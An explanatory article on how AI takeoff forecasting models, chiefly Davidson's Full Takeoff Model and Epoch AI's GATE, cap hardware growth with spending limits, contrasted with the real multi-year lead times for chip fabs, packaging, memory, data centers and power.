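# How AI takeoff models limit hardware growth: spending ceilings and physical lead times

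## From spending to running chips: what AI takeoff models calculate

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it. Forecasters and economists build numerical models of this period to estimate how long it might last and how it might affect economic growth. Computing hardware is central to these models because a developer with more chips can train more capable AI systems and run more copies of them. Modellers therefore have to decide how fast the world can add chips. The real rate depends on chip factories, memory plants and power supply, which take years to expand, but most takeoff models leave these out and limit spending on hardware instead.

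Tom Davidson built the best-known model of this kind, the Full Takeoff Model, and described it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI, a research institute, later published *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in which an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption and several kinds of investment. Both models use the same chain of cause and effect, but they limit hardware growth at different points in it.

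Davidson measures takeoff as the number of years from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the change profitably, and within a year if they gave it priority. The measure is of what AI could do, so actual adoption may come later. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions. Among those that reached full automation before 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with 10% under 0.8 years and 10% over 12.5. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary on the model's website, gives a median of 3.6 years. With either median, a factory that takes two years to build would take more than half as long as the takeoff itself.

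### Effective compute

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. An Nvidia H100, the leading chip for AI training when Epoch AI wrote the GATE paper, performs about 10^15 of them per second, or roughly 3 × 10^22 if it runs continuously for a year. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so modellers use effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by a measure of software quality. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with 2025 software might be equivalent to ten operations with 2020 software.

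For the largest training run at any time, he writes

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

The three terms multiply, so their growth rates add if they are continuous (a quantity growing at rate g rises by a factor of e^(gt) in t years). In an example from the full *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year and the other two terms at 40% each, so effective compute grows at 110% a year and takes about 13 years to increase a millionfold.

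A limit on hardware spending acts on only one of the three terms. Software can keep improving even if no new factories open, so a tight limit slows takeoff but doesn't necessarily stop it. The *GATE* paper is explicit that better software makes every chip already running more useful, while a better chip design helps only those who buy new chips. Hardware improvements therefore spread only as fast as people install new machines.

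### The loop

In AI takeoff models, companies buy chips, which add to the compute stock, the computing capacity installed at a given time, measured in operations per year. Developers use part of the stock to train new systems and part to run existing ones. A model is trained once and can then be copied by anyone with the files, but running it takes compute every time. A larger training run widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and more compute for running systems puts more AI workers on each task. As AI takes over tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more chips.

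In Davidson's simple case, AI takes over half of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so output at least doubles as long as AI keeps pace on its own half. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), which is 1.25 for a fifth of tasks and 4 for three quarters. Higher output growth then raises spending growth. If output growth goes from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training runs also grows 4 percentage points faster in his model. Automation also speeds up research on chips and software. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years when rising human investment alone drives it and about 5 years when AI's own work also speeds it up.

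### Two identities

All of this rests on two pieces of accounting. The first concerns the stock:

next year's stock = this year's stock − depreciation + additions.

Additions are the new computing capacity installed in a year, and depreciation is the capacity that drops out. The second identity ties additions to money:

additions = spending ÷ price of a unit of compute.

In symbols, Q(t+1) = (1 − δ)Q(t) + A(t) and A(t) = I(t)/p(t), where Q is the stock, δ the depreciation rate, A additions, I spending and p the price. *GATE* uses the same relation in continuous time, with operations per dollar in place of the price. An H100 at about $30,000 provides roughly 10^18 operations a year per dollar. Epoch AI starts its simulations with compute spending of $200 billion a year, which would buy about 2 × 10^29 operations a year at that rate. This estimate is somewhat high, since large buyers also pay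 for cooling, power delivery and fast links between chips.

The two identities work together in this example, which has a starting stock of 100 units, a constant price of 1 and depreciation of 30% a year. In one case spending stays at 60, and in the other it starts at 60 and doubles every year.

| Year | Steady spending: additions | Steady spending: stock at year's end | Doubling spending: additions | Doubling spending: stock at year's end |
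|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 130 | 60 | 130 |
| 2 | 60 | 151 | 120 | 211 |
| 3 | 60 | 166 | 240 | 388 |

With steady spending, the stock grows more slowly each year and levels off at 200, where the 30% that drops out each year equals the 60 that arrives. If spending doubles each year, the stock grows by 30%, then 62%, then 84%, gradually approaching the growth rate of spending. The growth rate of spending or additions can therefore differ from that of the stock, and the two are easy to confuse when reading this literature. Davidson's headline figures for global chip spending, for instance, refer to yearly production, though his model also tracks the stock.

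The 30% depreciation rate is Epoch AI's default, and the evidence for it is thin. According to Epoch AI's documentation, it comes from a reliability study of Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose 18,688 graphics processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. A 2.8-year life implies a rate nearer 36%, but replacements fitted in 2017 often lasted beyond three years, so 30% is a fair rounding for that one machine. The GATE paper adds a second reason, that newer chips make older ones uncompetitive. This fits the equation less well, because the stock counts operations per year, and an outdated chip performs as many as it did when new until its owner switches it off. At 15% depreciation, steady spending in the example would bring the stock to 400 instead of 200.

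The price deserves at least as much attention. In the table, doubling spending every year has the same effect as keeping it steady while the price halves every year. But if chipmakers have no spare capacity and the price doubles along with spending, buyers pay 120 and then 240 for the same 60 units, and the stock follows the steady path. The identity holds in all these cases because it is true by definition, so it gives a forecast only once the modeller specifies how the price responds when everybody wants chips at the same time. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson grants that large demand could push chip prices back up, by an amount that depends on how quickly production can expand, but says he has not analysed the effect.

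Analysts also apply the second identity to real data. To count Google's in-house AI chips, Epoch AI estimates what Google spends on them, partly from the earnings commentary of its supplier Broadcom, and divides this by an estimated average price per chip. Companies usually sell finished chips weeks or months after other firms have made the silicon, the high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins them. A related Epoch AI project, which compares chip production with the supply of components, therefore assigns the demand for components to an earlier quarter than the sale. The identity as modellers write it leaves out this delay and treats spending as adding capacity in the same period.

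### Why the loop needs a limit

Suppose a unit of compute costs 1, loses 30% of its capacity a year, and ties up money that could earn 10% a year elsewhere. Owning it then costs about 0.4 a year. Buyers add units as long as an extra unit earns more than that. Each further unit usually earns a little less than the one before, so they eventually stop, say at 100 units. Now suppose AI improves, so that each unit earns far more and buyers stop at 1,000 instead. The two identities let them reach 1,000 within the year. They order 930 units instead of the previous 30, and in the model they get them all at the old price. If the modeller shortens the time step from a year to a day, the units arrive in a day. Once AI can do every task, extra compute need not run into a shortage of human labour, so there may be no stopping point, and buyers may want as much compute as the world can pay for.

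Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Spending one year of that money on chips at the H100's price would buy fifty times the hardware additions that Epoch AI's simulations start with, which is more than any chip industry could supply. In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson lists the immense complexity of the chip supply chain among the reasons more money may not bring faster progress.

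The models do include some limits on growth, but these don't reflect how long hardware takes to build. Epoch AI caps usable compute at 2 × 10^38 operations a year because the waste heat would otherwise become dangerous. That is about a billion times the compute added per year at the start, so the cap limits how far growth can go but has almost no effect on its speed. The planner in GATE also prefers not to sacrifice too much present consumption for future consumption, which moderates investment, but this preference is unrelated to how long a factory takes to build.

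A fixed rate of reinvestment limits the loop more directly. A technical note from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives the resulting growth rate under full automation as s × q − δ, where s is the share of output that goes into new machines, q is the yearly output per unit of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. This is the stock identity again, with additions written as a share of what the stock produces. If a dollar of machines yields 50 cents of output a year, owners reinvest 40% of that output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows at 15% a year. The leap disappears if s stays fixed, but returns if s jumps when AI becomes valuable.

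### Stand-ins

Modellers therefore add a restriction, usually a simple limit that stands in for a physical process the model does not describe. One example is Davidson's limit on spending growth. He guessed its value from past semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime, so the limit partly reflects how long construction takes. He calls his treatment of investment before and after the world grasps AI's value "hacky assumptions". Epoch AI likewise justifies its rising cost of expansion partly by factory construction times.

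A stand-in makes the model easier to solve, which is a good reason to accept one. *GATE* already requires a numerical optimiser because its equations can't be solved on paper, and a model with real factories would also have to track every project under way. A stand-in is good enough if it gives roughly the right path for the quantity of interest across the cases people use the model for. That may be easy for a rough picture of how automation and investment reinforce each other. Epoch AI recommends GATE for this sort of qualitative question and warns that its numbers are much less reliable. Getting the path roughly right is much harder when the quantity of interest is the length of a takeoff that may last only three years.

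A stand-in can also fail when conditions differ from those the modeller used to set it. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thought it better than earlier models on how AI earns money and how that money funds more factories, but he could not see how it handles the possibility that AI changes how fast factories are built. If AI shortened construction, a limit fitted to past construction times would be too tight. Inputs from 2023 can also be far out of date. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, an update to Davidson's model, puts recent growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, against about 2.5-fold in the original. That gap reflects both better algorithms and bigger training runs, so it does not directly show whether the hardware limit is wrong.

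Three limits on money are in use, along with two physical alternatives:

- A growth ceiling sets a maximum yearly growth rate for spending on hardware, as in the Full Takeoff Model.
- A share ceiling sets a maximum fraction of world output that can go to compute.
- An adjustment cost makes each unit of capacity dearer the faster the stock expands, as in GATE.
- A capacity model tracks the factories themselves, as in *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, where each sector can grow only as fast as its installed capacity and the demands of other sectors allow.
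- A time-to-build model, the economists' name for a lead time in equations, puts a fixed delay between paying for capacity and having it run.

The identities alone cannot express the last of these, the lead time. With a two-year lead time, the chips that start running this year are the ones buyers ordered two years ago, and no amount of money offered today can add to them. The limits on money restrict how much buyers spend or how much they get for it, but whatever they buy starts running at once. This leaves open whether a limit on money can still act like a limit on time.

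## How long it takes to add chip and data-center capacity

The delays that takeoff models leave out start at the chip factory, or fab, where machines make circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced chips that AI developers use. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in April, chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to go from first production to full output. The total of three to five years is longer than the median takeoff in Davidson's simulations (2.9 years), so a fab started on the first day of a median-length takeoff would reach full output only after the takeoff had ended.

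### From an empty site to a running chip

Construction starts with the shell, the building that holds the clean rooms and the supply lines for power, water and gases. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, VerWey (2021) estimated that the shell makes up 20% to 40% of the capital cost of a new site, with machines making up most of the rest. Permits come before construction. On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), Wei said the company was applying for permits for its fourth fab in Arizona while building the third.

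Engineers then move in the tools, including lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light and comes only from the Dutch company ASML, and one machine fills 40 freight containers. A chipmaker can order tools while the shell is going up but can't install them until the clean rooms are ready. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, the builders had finished by January 2026 and tool installation was to follow during the year. Volume production should start in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call. That is about a year and a half after the building was finished.

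During the ramp, engineers put more wafers through the factory and reduce the share of defective chips. TSMC's newest process, called 2-nanometer (smaller numbers mark newer generations), entered volume production at the end of 2025. It brought in 3% of wafer sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The company expects its yearly 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. The sales figures show how small a share a new process still has three quarters after it starts, but they combine several buildings ramping at once, so they don't isolate the ramp of a single fab.

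Finished wafers go to packaging plants, which mount processors and memory close together on a shared base so data can pass between them quickly. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. A new packaging method takes a few years to reach the market. In April, TSMC was building a pilot line for a method that uses large panels, and it expected production "a couple of years later".

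High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make these chips in their own fabs, which also take time to build, equip and ramp up. In VerWey's data, the average South Korean fab took 620 days from the start of construction to first production, but this is only a rough guide for memory because the average includes fabs for every kind of chip. Memory also competes with processors for factory capacity, because TSMC uses its 3-nanometer process for both AI processors and the base dies at the bottom of some memory stacks.

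A large data center takes very roughly one to three years to build, or less if the developer fits out an existing building. Power can take longer. When TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, asked cloud companies whether they had enough electricity, they told him they had planned for it five to six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. They had a motive to say so, since they wanted TSMC to build more fabs. By October, though, TSMC had sent its own staff to check construction and power at American data centers, and Wei said the feedback was good. If he is right, the largest cloud companies had enough power in 2026 because they began working on it around 2020, an advantage that a developer starting now lacks.

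| Stage | Approximate duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New fab, start of construction to first production | 1.6 to 2.1 years | Regional averages for 1990 to 2020, VerWey |
| New fab, building time | 2 to 3 years | General rule, TSMC |
| Tools, finished building to volume production | 1.5 years (part of the building time) | Second Arizona fab, 张 |
| Ramp | 1 to 2 years | General rule, TSMC |
| New packaging method, pilot line to production | 2 years | Panel packaging, TSMC |
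| Memory fab, start of construction to first production | 1.7 years, then a ramp | South Korean average, VerWey |
| Data center | 1 to 3 years | Rule of thumb |
| Power supply | 5 to 6 years of planning | Cloud companies, as reported by TSMC |

Within a fab, building the shell, installing the tools and ramping up production have to happen in sequence. Fabs, data centers and power supply can be built at the same time, so if companies started them all on the same day, they would wait as long as the longest project takes. If a fab and its ramp take four years, a data center two and power five, the wait would be five years instead of the eleven needed to build them one after another. Chips still have to go from wafer to package to server to data center in order, which adds some months even when every plant is ready.

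### What the 635 factories show

VerWey used a commercial database to time 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days (1.9 years) to go from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea (620), Taiwan (654), Europe and the Middle East (690), China (701), the Americas (736) and Southeast Asia (781). Epoch AI uses these figures to justify the adjustment cost in GATE.

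Build times for new fabs rose in the United States from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, but fell in China from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Size seems to matter less than location. Among the largest fabs, those able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month, regional averages ranged from 655 to 731 days.

These numbers understate the wait for useful capacity. VerWey measured from the start of construction to the start of production, which leaves out permits, design and the production ramp. He also counted only projects that were producing by December 2020, so the sample misses slow projects begun late in the 2010s and makes that decade look quicker than it was. On the other hand, he left out expansions of existing sites, which TSMC and Samsung often undertake and which may go faster because the land, utilities and trained workforce are already there.

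Wei's figure of two to three years is somewhat longer than VerWey's average. Wei had a reason to stress how hard the business is, because he was answering a question about rivals, including Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to build his own fabs. An engineering executive quoted by the market research firm TrendForce (2025) gave a figure of about 19 months for a recent large fab in Taiwan and said that American fabs take twice as long. VerWey's data for the 2010s show a smaller gap, with fabs taking about 21 months in Taiwan and 30 in the United States.

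TSMC's schedule is mostly consistent with Wei's figure. Work on its second fab in Japan had started by January 2026, and volume production is due in 2028. TSMC is adding capacity faster at its home site in Tainan, where it announced an extra 3-nanometer fab in April for the first half of 2027 and another in October for the first half of 2028. Work may well have begun before the announcements, and the first of these fabs is being added to an existing cluster, a kind of expansion that VerWey excluded. A company with land, staff and suppliers in place can apparently add a factory within one to two years of announcing it. A newcomer building on an empty site would probably need at least as long as Wei's figure.

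### How far TSMC's plans moved in 2026

TSMC revised its plans on almost every quarterly call of the year.

| Call | Capital budget for 2026 | Changes to the building plan | Wei on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| January (TSMC) | $52–56 billion | Earlier dates in Taiwan and Arizona, more land in Arizona | Very tight, with a gap to narrow this year and next |
| April (TSMC) | Near the top of that range | Three more 3-nanometer fabs, due in 2027 and 2028 | Very tight, and likely to stay so |
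| July (TSMC) | $60–64 billion | $100 billion more for Arizona, probably four or more fabs | The gap is "so big" |
| October (张) | Unchanged | Another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan | Demand for advanced chips still extremely strong |

Of the three "new" 3-nanometer fabs in TSMC's April plan, only the one in Tainan was an extra building. TSMC had already finished the Arizona building and begun the Japanese one, so for those two it was deciding which process to install. By October the company had nearly 20 fabs under construction, with 13 planned in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years.

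The midpoint of TSMC's capital budget rose by 15% between January and July. Over the same year, the start date of its second Arizona fab moved from "the second half" of 2027 to the third quarter, at most three months earlier. Spending the money also took time. TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, so it would need to spend at least another $19 billion in the fourth quarter, more than in any earlier quarter of the year, to reach the bottom of its budget range.

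The shortfall is harder to track because Wei gave no wafer figures when he described it. His tone had become more urgent by June, when he said at a news conference after the shareholder meeting that supply restrictions were everywhere. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, reported him as saying that TSMC was also short of chipmaking tools and that toolmakers blamed their component suppliers. In July the finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottleneck because TSMC prepares capacity with toolmakers well in advance. Both statements could be true if TSMC had booked tools for fabs already planned but could not easily get more. In October Huang acknowledged that tools were in tight supply.

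### Four properties of physical expansion

Suppose that existing fabs make 100 units of computing capacity a year, and that chipmakers start building fabs that will make another 100. Construction takes two and a half years and output then climbs steadily for a year and a half, which are the midpoints of Wei's ranges. Yearly additions to the compute stock are 100 in the first two years, 108 in the third, 167 in the fourth and 200 from the fifth onward. If the stock was steady at the start and loses 30% a year, it is only 45% larger at the end of the fifth year, even though yearly additions have doubled. In a model where spending buys capacity at once, additions would have doubled in the first year, but here the new fabs add nothing until construction ends, however much anyone spends in the meantime.

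Chipmakers therefore have to act on forecasts. The output of new fabs in 2029 will depend largely on what TSMC and its customers expected in 2025 and 2026. In January Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real, because careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for the company. He discounts his customers' forecasts because he thinks their chief executives ought to be aggressive. In July he said of the combined forecasts, "All the truth together is not a truth." TSMC also inspects data centers to make sure that its chips won't sit in storage. This caution makes sense because TSMC would be left with empty fabs if demand fell short, but capacity will be too low if AI improves faster than chipmakers expected.

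A finished fab keeps producing chips for years. In the example, additions stay at 200 after the fifth year without further spending on new fabs. Real fabs need maintenance and new parts, but they remain profitable for a long time. According to Huang, the profit margin on an older process is generally very high once TSMC has written off the cost of the machines. The 7-nanometer process, four generations behind the upcoming A14, still brought in 10% of TSMC's wafer sales in the third quarter of 2026. A burst of building therefore raises chip supply for many years, even if investment later falls.

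The stage with the least capacity limits output. If there are wafers for 10 million processors a year, memory for 8 million and packaging for 7 million, the industry can finish 7 million. Doubling the wafer supply alone would not raise output, and doubling packaging capacity alone would raise it only to 8 million, because memory would then be the limit. Output is min(W, M, P), where W, M and P are the numbers of processors a year that the wafer, memory and packaging supplies can support. Data-center space and power add two more terms to the minimum when counting the processors that can run.

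The scarcest stage of production today may not have the longest lead time. Packaging limited some of TSMC's customers in July 2026, but companies can probably expand packaging capacity sooner than they can build a fab. The scarcest stage limits output this year, but the time the industry needs to respond to an unexpected rise in demand depends on the longest lead time among the stages without spare capacity.

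### What money can speed up

Money has the most effect where factories already exist. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer work, shifting orders between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines, and getting more wafers out of its existing machines. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the 3-nanometer share of wafer sales rose from 28% to 33% while TSMC's total revenue grew by 39%. Sales of 3-nanometer wafers therefore rose by roughly 60% in nine months, before any of the fabs announced in April had opened. Higher prices may account for part of this, and conversion takes tools away from 5-nanometer production. Still, a model that allowed no growth during the lead time would be too strict.

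Chipmakers can also shorten construction by paying for overtime and extra crews or by asking toolmakers to deliver early. The small change in the Arizona date suggests that the gains are modest once a project is well under way. Building shells in advance could save more time. The shell is the cheaper part of a fab, and a company that already had one would only need to install the tools, which took about a year and a half in Arizona, and ramp up production. But it would have to pay for the shell before knowing whether the demand will come.

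Paying for priority gets one buyer's chips made sooner and another's later. TSMC says it doesn't favor some customers over others, but doing so wouldn't change its total output. Similarly, a chipmaker that secures an earlier delivery slot for tools takes it from a competitor.

Buyers can also look for other suppliers. Wei welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology in July because it would relieve TSMC's own lines, and in October he said TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab. The alternatives are weaker for the wafers themselves. Rißka argued in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*, a German report on the June shareholder meeting, that Samsung had missed its chance to expand and Intel had postponed its expansion, so neither could fill the gap. Moving a design is also slow. Wei said a chip designer needs two to three years to make full use of an advanced process, and the finished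 product then takes another one to two years to ramp up.

Spending more hardly shortens some delays. Engineers can't install tools in an unfinished clean room or learn to reduce defects using machines that haven't arrived. TSMC says that developing a new process such as A14, building capacity for it and ramping up production takes five to seven years. Permits depend on governments, and VerWey recommends faster environmental reviews to shorten American construction times.

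Tools are an intermediate case, because money can expand their supply but only after another lead time. On the July call, an analyst mentioned that ASML had just announced more capacity to build extreme ultraviolet machines in 2028. A chipmaker that wants more of these machines than ASML can now build would have to wait about two years, then install them and ramp up production.

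## A ceiling on how fast spending grows: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

A growth ceiling comes down to one formula. If I(t) is spending on hardware at time t and g is its maximum yearly growth rate, then

I(t) ≤ I(0) × e^(gt).

With g at 22%, the rate Davidson uses, spending of $100 billion can reach at most $125 billion after one year and $155 billion after two. Doubling takes a little over three years.

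The formula contains no delay, so spending can start to grow on the day demand rises. But it rules out sudden jumps, even when factories could handle them, because the ceiling depends on last year's spending. A limit based on lead times depends instead on what was built years earlier. If spending halves in a recession and demand then returns, spending takes more than three years to return to its old level under a 22% ceiling, even though the factories that met the old demand are still standing.

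### How the model works

Davidson guesses that training an AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take about 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020. His best guess is that training an AI able to perform 20% of those tasks would take fewer operations by a factor of about 10,000, though he finds any factor from 10 to 100 million plausible. He calls this factor the effective FLOP gap. Takeoff lasts roughly as long as developers need to increase the effective compute of their largest training run by that factor.

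The compute requirement comes from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated it from comparisons with brains and other biological systems. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* also cites the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose work on automation Davidson adapted. In his version, tasks that AI can't yet do limit overall progress, so speeding up half of the work in chip research doesn't double its pace. Epoch AI wrote the code and put it online as a playground where users can change the inputs. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, includes a "superficial" analysis of which inputs matter most.

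Before running the full simulation, Davidson estimated takeoff speed by hand, leaving out any help from AI itself. He found that effective compute in the largest training run would grow about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year later. He used an average of roughly threefold a year, which would cross a 10,000-fold gap in about eight years.

Fivefold growth a year is a continuous growth rate of about 160%, and 2.5-fold growth is about 92%. Growth in the world's supply of chips contributes 22 percentage points to each. The ceiling on hardware growth therefore determines about a seventh of the growth rate at the start and a quarter of it later. The rest comes from better software, better chips and the use of a larger share of the world's chips in one training run.

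### Wake-up

Davidson thinks governments, technology companies and investors underrate what advanced AI will be worth. He calls the point when they recognize its value "wake-up". This will happen at the latest when AI systems are producing trillions of dollars a year, but he expects impressive demonstrations to trigger it much sooner. He considers it very likely to have happened by the time AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks.

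The simulation needs a threshold to set the date of wake-up. Suppose wake-up happens when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson estimates that automating 20% of tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to world output, so automating 6% could add about $3 trillion. That is 150 times his estimate of the AI chip market when he wrote, about $20 billion a year, which helps explain why he expects investors to respond. However, the $3 trillion assumes that companies deploy AI wherever it is profitable, and investors may wait for actual revenue.

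A single wake-up date also assumes that everyone wakes up at the same time. Chipmakers may wake up later than their customers, as TSMC's caution about its customers' forecasts suggests.

The table shows growth rates from the *Takeoff speeds report* before and after wake-up, as continuous yearly rates. The rate for chips before wake-up follows from Davidson's guess that the world's computing capacity would grow about fivefold by 2030.

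| Quantity | Before wake-up | After wake-up, best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced worldwide | About 20% | 22% | 10–40% |
| Share of the world's compute in the largest training run | Rises about 80-fold by 2030, then constant | 75% | 55–450% |
| Spending on chip research | 4–5% | 17% | 8–35% |
| Spending on software research | About 20% | 25% | 15–40% |

Davidson calls these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and says one significant figure would suit them better than two. Even so, the table shows where he expects wake-up to make a difference. Chip production hardly speeds up, while the growth of chip research more than triples. The largest training run's share of the world's compute, which has stopped growing by wake-up, starts growing again.

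### Where the 22% comes from

For the growth of chip production, Davidson looked at four precedents in the *Takeoff speeds report*.

| Precedent | Growth rates he found | What he took from them |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| TSMC revenue | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a fab, read as a doubling time | 14–35% | 10–25% |

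Davidson gave the first range little weight because ordinary demand limits semiconductor revenue, and demand after wake-up would be very unusual. The midpoints of the other three ranges are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average about 22%.

All three are meant to measure how fast production can grow when customers will buy everything produced. TSMC can grow by taking business from rivals, so weak demand limits its growth less than the industry's. Its capital spending was growing at 35% a year but its workforce at only 8%, and Davidson doubted that output could keep growing at 30% without faster hiring. During the war, factories that made other goods switched to munitions. Davidson gave this precedent less weight because a car plant can't be refitted to make advanced chips and the chip supply chain is much more complicated.

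The last precedent is the only one that uses a lead time directly. Davidson found estimates of two to five years to build a fab and asked what growth would follow if the number of fabs doubled in that time. He imagines the experts at each fab helping to build another and training its staff, which he thinks is somewhat aggressive. Doubling in two years means growth of 35% a year, and doubling in five means 14%. If we instead use TSMC's three to five years for construction and ramp together, the range would be 14% to 23%, which puts 22% near the top.

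This conversion keeps the average pace of building and loses the wait, because growth of 23% a year adds something from the first week.

Davidson believes that after wake-up the difficulty of designing and making chips will limit the supply of compute, and that buyers will take whatever the industry can produce. His 22% growth rate therefore doesn't depend on investors' willingness to pay, which affects only the date of wake-up and the maximum share of world output spent on chips. Once spending reaches that share, it grows no faster than the economy. He would be surprised by growth under 10% in a world trying its best to make more chips, or over 40%, which would mean doubling production in under 21 months with a workforce that needs specialised skills.

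Davidson writes of dollars spent on compute but says he is really thinking of the number of chips. He ignores any rise in the price of a chip of given quality, and he counts every gain in operations per dollar as a result of research. A growth ceiling in the Full Takeoff Model is therefore a limit on chip output, stated in dollars. If production grew by 22% a year and scarcity raised prices enough that buyers' actual spending grew by 45%, the model's assumption would still be correct. Anyone who checks his 22% against company accounts has to remove price changes first.

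The ceiling also rises during takeoff, because spending on chips grows faster when the economy does. The starting ceiling of 22% is 19 points above normal economic growth of 3%. If the same margin held once AI had raised economic growth to 30%, chip production would grow by 49% a year and double every 17 months, which is faster than the upper end of Davidson's own range. This could be defensible because AI would by then be helping to design and run the factories. But AI might not make concrete cure or lithography machines arrive any sooner, and the higher ceiling applies as soon as the economy speeds up.

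### Research spending and the largest training run

Davidson's evidence on how fast chip research spending can grow comes from government programmes and fast-growing companies. American spending on defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and on space research by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, from a small base. Nvidia's research budget grew by 19% a year from 2016 to 2021 and ASML's by 17%, but TSMC's by only 4% to 5%. He chose 17%, a little above most of these precedents, for reasons that concern incentives and people rather than factories. He expects the rewards to be larger and thinks that people from finance, physics and other areas of materials science could move into the field. For software he chose 25%, since the field is smaller and was already growing at 20% or more.

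Faster growth in research spending takes a long time to show up in better chips. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles operations per dollar 5.2 times. If cumulative spending grew by 17% a year, operations per dollar would grow by 88% a year. But the cumulative total includes decades of past research, so a few years of faster spending add only modestly to it. If annual spending had grown by 5% a year for a long time and then switched to 17%, the total would be growing by about 8% a year after five years and 12% after ten. Operations per dollar would be growing by about 44% and 61% a year at those points, up from 26% at the start. This lag is longer than the time it takes to build a fab.

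Davidson worries that this part of the model is too slow. After wake-up, companies and governments might raise their research budgets all at once, but in the Full Takeoff Model the budgets only start growing faster. A sudden jump is more plausible for research than for chip production, since a company can hire scientists who already exist.

A developer can raise the share of compute used in the largest training run without anyone making more chips. Davidson thinks one run could use at most about 10% of the world's yearly computing capacity, for example 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022 the largest known run used a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of that. He expected the cost of the largest run to rise from about $10 million to about $4 billion by 2030, which would close most of that gap and leave room for another 10- to 100-fold increase after wake-up.

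Davidson's report gives two rates for this increase. He starts from the 150% a year that he estimates for 2012 to 2018 and lowers it to 110%, or a tenfold rise every two years, because linking ever more chips into one run is a hard engineering problem. But the summary and final calculations use 75%, at which a tenfold rise takes three years.

At 75% or 110%, reallocation is much faster than building factories. *Takeoff speeds report* includes a scenario in which one company buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and makes its training run a hundred times larger. That would close the effective FLOP gap if the gap were only a hundredfold. Lead times for new fabs would make no difference, because the chips come from fabs that are already running. Davidson says developers could prevent such a sudden jump by scaling up their training runs earlier, when AI is still weak, though he doesn't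 go as far as recommending it.

### What the model delays

The playground's inputs include a one-year "hardware adoption delay" between researchers improving a chip design and the industry selling chips that use it. Davidson has explained that the year is an average over improvements that need new fabs and improvements that don't. The new chips then take time to replace the old ones. If production grows by 22% a year and 30% of the stock drops out each year, the new generation makes up about 44% of the chips in use after one year and 68% after two.

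The model delays an improved chip that needs a new fab by a year on average, but it has no delay for building a new fab to make more of today's chips. When a reader suggested that a rush for new fabs would force toolmakers such as ASML to build factories of their own first, Davidson agreed that the delay could then be much longer than a year. The model doesn't lengthen its one-year delay in a rush, so a simulation with a very steep rise in demand in effect assumes that toolmakers have spare capacity.

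Another lag is that the compute stock adjusts gradually when chip production speeds up, which Davidson says makes takeoff slightly slower. This lag would exist even if a fab took a day to build.

### Objections

Critics have objected to how Davidson models both investment and supply. He assumes that companies invest more in AI each year after wake-up, without checking that the investment is profitable. He has called this a significant weakness of the report. If AI companies capture little of the value they create, he suggests, they might be unable to raise more than, say, $5 billion for a training run even after many investors have woken up. Epoch AI's *GATE* removes this assumption by having a planner choose how much to invest, but it then needs a cost of rapid expansion to keep investment from jumping.

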